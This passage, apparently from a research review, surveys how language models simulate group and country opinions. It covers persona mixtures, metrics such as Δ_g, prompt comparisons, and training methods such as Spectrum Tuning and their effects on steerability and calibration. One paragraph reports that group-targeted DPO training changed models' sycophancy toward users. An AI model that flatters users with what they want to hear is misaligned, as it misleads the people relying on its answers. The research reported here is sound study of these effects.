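Reweighting also assumes that a group's opinions are the same in both places. This would be wrong if homeowners in the second city opposed the tram because it would run past their houses. The assumption is harder to defend between countries, and Abels and colleagues avoid it by building new personas from each country's survey respondents. Simulating Moldova this way requires survey records from Moldova, whereas reweighting homeowners and renters requires only a census.

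A single policy that answers "support" 62% of the time has no group weights to change, and its total is not enough to predict support in the second city. If we know only that support is 0.62 in a city split 60–40, support in a city split 30–70 could be anything from 0.335 to 0.81, depending on how the two groups differ. The developer has to retrain the policy on a survey of the second city, or describe that city in the prompt and rely on the model to estimate the effect. The persona mixture is clearly easier to steer in this way, as long as its groups are accurate.

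### Groups that are too different or too similar

Real simulations often resemble the caricatures. *Answering the persona, not the person* matched simulated Europeans to real survey respondents. The personas' attributes explained about 19% of the variance in the real people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. In the tram example, group membership explains half of the variance in real answers and all of it in the caricatures'.

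Other personas are too similar to one another. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. For each question, it averages the countries' answer distributions and calculates how far each country diverges from that average. It then divides the mean divergence among simulated countries by the mean among real ones.

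The tests covered four open-weight models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3.5-27B, using six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a personality test in three. Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between two distributions, so the last column of the table converts the results into approximate sizes of that difference.

| Prompt | Divergence between countries, relative to real | Approximate size of differences |
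|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% | 1.4 to 2.2 times real |
| Short personas expanded into profiles | 44–99% | 0.7 to 1.0 times real |
| Detailed personas from a fixed list of attributes | 14–59% | 0.4 to 0.8 times real |

The detailed personas reduced the differences between countries most for every model and survey, but they came closest to the countries' real answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. With Qwen3.5-27B on the World Values Survey, their average divergence from those answers was 0.085, compared with 0.247 for the prompt that gave only the country.

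The usual score barely changes when a simulation flattens the differences between countries, because those differences are much smaller than the simulation's other errors. On the World Values Survey questions, replacing every country's real answers with the six-country average would produce only 9% of the typical simulation's error. A researcher who chose a method by average fit could therefore pick one that barely distinguishes Kenya from Germany.

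The detailed personas' attributes were drawn from the same list for every country, which may explain much of the flattening. The result is therefore stronger evidence against building personas this way than against adding detail in general. The measure also ignores the direction of differences between countries, so two countries that swapped places could still score 100%.

### Movement toward the right answer

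When a researcher asks for a named group, a change in the model's answers proves only that it reacted to the name. Wu and Bodhwani give a test that compares the change with independent data from the group. Let $P_H^g$ be the real answer distribution of group $g$, $P_0$ the model's distribution without the request, $P_g$ its distribution with the request, and $D$ a distance. Then calculate

$$\Delta_g=D(P_0,P_H^g)-D(P_g,P_H^g).$$

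A positive value means that the request brought the model closer to the group. A request that moves the model in the right direction can still get a negative value if it moves the model much too far. This happened with Durmus and colleagues' question about sex between unmarried adults when the model was asked for a Russian's answer. With every answer except "morally unacceptable" combined into one category, the model's total variation distance from real Russians rose from 0.30 to 0.43, so $\Delta_g$ is −0.13.

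Wu and Bodhwani add that an improvement should hold when the request is reworded, and that the model's answers should barely change on questions where the groups hardly differ.

A request for a stance should be judged differently from a request to simulate a group. If a user asks for the case against the fireworks ban, every reply should oppose it, but if a researcher asks the model to simulate renters, 35% of the replies should support it. A model that always gives a group's most common answer may therefore adopt stances very well but simulate groups poorly.

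### User, persona or prediction

Different ways of telling a model about a country have different effects. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts. One stated the user's country ("I am from Kenya"), another asked the model to answer as if it were from that country, and the third asked how someone from there would answer. The comparison used 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries, with prompts in a language used in each country's interviews.

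For each prompt, the table shows how far the answer moved from the model's answer in English with no country mentioned. It also shows how much closer the answer came to the country's real answers, which is the same test as $\Delta_g$.

| Model | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
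| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

The prediction prompt worked best for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained about the same from all three prompts. Most of the movement produced no gain. For GPT-5.4, the gain was 28% of the movement with the prediction prompt, 16% with the persona prompt and 4% with the prompt that gave the user's country. The 4% isn't necessarily a failure, since a user who mentions Kenya hasn't asked for a typical Kenyan opinion.

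Gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose values differ most visibly from the models' defaults. They were small for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for those three countries were worse than its default answers. Predictions improved most on religion, while trust in institutions and views of democracy remained difficult. The models seem to predict the large, familiar contrasts between countries better than the subtle ones. That is a concern for simulating groups within one country, whose differences may be subtler.

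The experiment collected only one answer for each combination of model, prompt, question and country, and a single answer can't match a divided public. The scores therefore measure whether the model chose a more representative answer, not whether repeated answers would match the country's distribution of answers. The prediction prompt also ended with an instruction to pick the option closest to the model's own view if unsure, which may have weakened the effect.

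Countries may be unusually effective labels. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked models whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference that conflicted with it. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models could match the majority's choice, but they matched the spread of human answers only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

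Training can strengthen a model's response to other labels. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* steered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters toward 13 demographic groups, using prompts, supervised fine-tuning or DPO. DPO produced the largest and most consistent gains, but some groups gained much more than others from the same amount of training. It also changed the models' sycophancy, or how readily they told users what they wanted to hear. Sycophancy rose for some groups and fell for others, so the average changed little.

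### Predicting groups from a known total

A researcher can build a persona mixture without role-play by asking the model to predict each group's answer shares and then averaging the predictions with the population's weights. The researcher can still adjust the weights, and each group's prediction comes from the kind of prompt that worked best for most models in the country experiment.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It used 246 questions from a weekly American poll, with results for twenty subgroups, all published after the models were trained. It expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate.

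The best model estimated a subgroup's opinions as accurately as a sample of 27 of its members, which has a standard error of about nine percentage points on a question that splits 62–38. When the prompt also gave the result for the whole population, the model was as accurate as a sample of 163 members, which has a standard error of about four points. Using the population's result as the estimate for every group was only as accurate as a sample of 15, so the model added a good deal of information about how the groups differ.

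The known total helps because, as Bang and colleagues explain, one model's errors on related quantities overlap. If it overestimates a group's support, it has probably overestimated the whole population's support too. A simple correction uses this fact without another model call:

$$\hat p_g=p+(q_g-q),$$

where $p$ is the population's real share, and $q_g$ and $q$ are the model's predictions for the group and the population. Any error common to both predictions disappears. If the two errors are equally large and correlate at $\rho$, the correction multiplies the mean squared error by $2(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.8, this makes the prediction worth 2.5 times as many respondents.

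These models therefore predict how a group differs from the population better than they predict the group's opinion from scratch. For a researcher who already has a national poll and wants to estimate subgroup opinions, steering to named groups works much better than the results for unaided persona prompts suggest. The test measures predicted shares, so it doesn't show that the models could realistically play individual group members.

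### Training toward one side

Prompted personas require one model that can take every side. In experiments from October 2026, Dierking and colleagues examined how training that favours one side affects this ability. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible.

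The questions cover Hofstede's six value dimensions. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, for twelve runs in total. They tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

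A question counted as steerable only if the model preferred the requested answer whichever of the two values it was told to follow. It counted as recognized only if the model could also identify which answer expressed each value. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning.

| Share of new questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
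|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability fell to 27% after only 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The loss of recognition suggests that the model could no longer match a described value to the right answer, and that it seldom identified the answer but refused to give it. To test this, the researchers trained the finished models only on questions about which answer expresses a stated value. Steerability and recognition both recovered to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their one-sided default.

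This doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The prompts for the two tasks are worded alike, so practice on one may have directly helped with the other. A smaller experiment with Pew survey questions also complicates the explanation. Training Llama-3.1 toward the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

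The multiple-choice results also overstate what the model lost. The researchers removed the answer options, asked Llama to support the untrained side, and had another model rate its replies on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 fully supports the requested side. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so Llama could still argue for a side whose answer it almost never selected from a list.

One-sided training is a deliberately extreme case, since developers of commercial models train them on many objectives at once. Still, it shows a risk for prompted personas, because heavy training toward one outlook can damage the others. A mixture of separately trained policies avoids this problem, since each policy only has to represent its own side. Training one policy on a 62–38 split also avoids pushing it entirely to one side, but Dierking and colleagues don't establish whether matching a stance distribution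 preserves steerability.

### Spectrum Tuning

Other kinds of training can improve both steerability and calibration. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on tasks with many valid answers. Their dataset, Spectrum Suite, contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including people's survey answers, their preferences between chatbot replies, and random draws from numerical distributions.

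Each training sequence begins with a description of the task, followed by several examples in random order. In a survey task, the examples are one person's questions and answers. The loss counts only the answers, so for a description $d$ and answers $y_1,y_2,\dots$ it is

$$-\log p(y_1\mid d)-\log p(y_2\mid d,y_1)-\log p(y_3\mid d,y_1,y_2)-\cdots$$

(The formula leaves out the questions.) The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by giving each answer as often as people who fit that description do. For later answers, it also has to learn from the person's earlier answers. A model that did this perfectly would be the tram city's single policy with memory, which raises its prediction for the cycle lane from 62% to 81% after a "yes" on the tram. In a fifth of the sequences, the program leaves out the description, so the model has only the examples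 to use.

The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on data from sources not used in training. The table compares three versions of Gemma. Lower scores are better on the first two measures.

| Gemma-3-12B | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from GlobalOpinionQA shares | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Loss on individuals' World Values Survey answers | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
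| Accuracy on the same answers | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

Across the three models and seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning matched target distributions better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. For steerability, it had a lower loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Its accuracy was higher in three of those comparisons, about the same in 10 and lower in two.

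The loss depends on both how well a model learns from the examples and how sensible its probabilities are. Accuracy hardly changed, so much of the improvement in steerability may be an improvement in calibration. It is safer to conclude that calibration improved and the models got no worse at using a person's earlier answers. The test also steered models with examples, so it is weaker evidence about steering them with a group's name.

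When Sorensen and colleagues included only the last answer in each sequence in the training loss, the average divergence from target distributions rose from 0.069 to 0.103. When they included only the first answer, the divergence was 0.067, but the multiple-choice loss rose by 3%. One training run can therefore teach both abilities if the loss includes answers given with and without information about the person.

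### Whether calibration costs steerability

There is reason to expect a trade-off between overall accuracy and subgroup accuracy. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which covers simulated consumer panels, lists corrections that improved the overall result but made results for demographic subgroups worse. If total support is too low, adding the same amount to every group corrects the total but moves any group whose support was already too high further from the truth.

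Minimizing error can also lead a model to predict the same opinions for different groups when it has little information about them. Suppose two groups support a proposal at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, but the model has no information about which is which. Assigning the two rates at random gives an average squared error of 0.18, because half the time both predictions are off by 0.6. Predicting 0.5 for both groups gives an error of 0.09, but a model that does this can't be steered between them. Something similar may have happened to the fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues, which kept much of their improvement when the prompt named the wrong country.

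Training for calibration may damage other abilities too. Jo (2026) trained the small Llama-3.2 1B Instruct on OpinionQA answer shares in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. The Wasserstein distance on new questions fell from about 0.22 to 0.13, but a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost creative ability. Jo didn't test steering between groups, so this is only indirect evidence that calibration training harms it.

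*SimBench* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models better simulators on questions where most people agree and worse on questions where they disagree. Sorensen and colleagues likewise suggest that giving the single best chat reply may conflict with both calibration and steerability. If so, ordinary post-training can harm both.

The opposing view is that both depend on accurate conditional distributions, meaning the right answer shares for each group. If these are accurate, any correct set of weights gives an accurate total, and a request for one group gives that group's real answers. Spectrum Tuning and SubPOP's transfer to groups missing from its training data support this view. So does the poll experiment, in which giving the model an accurate total made its subgroup estimates much better.

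A model's default and its steerability can also change separately. In Dierking and colleagues' DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the default became almost completely one-sided at every training strength. But the model followed both sides on more than 80% of questions after the weakest training, compared with under 25% after the strongest. A badly calibrated default is therefore weak evidence that a model can't be steered.

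The evidence suggests that calibration needn't reduce steerability, but the training target has to include the groups. A policy trained only to reproduce 62% support can reach its target without learning anything about group A or group B. A model trained on the labelled rates of 0.9 and 0.2 can answer for either group, and a researcher can average its answers for any city where those rates hold. That model supplies the components of a persona mixture, even though the developer trained only one network.
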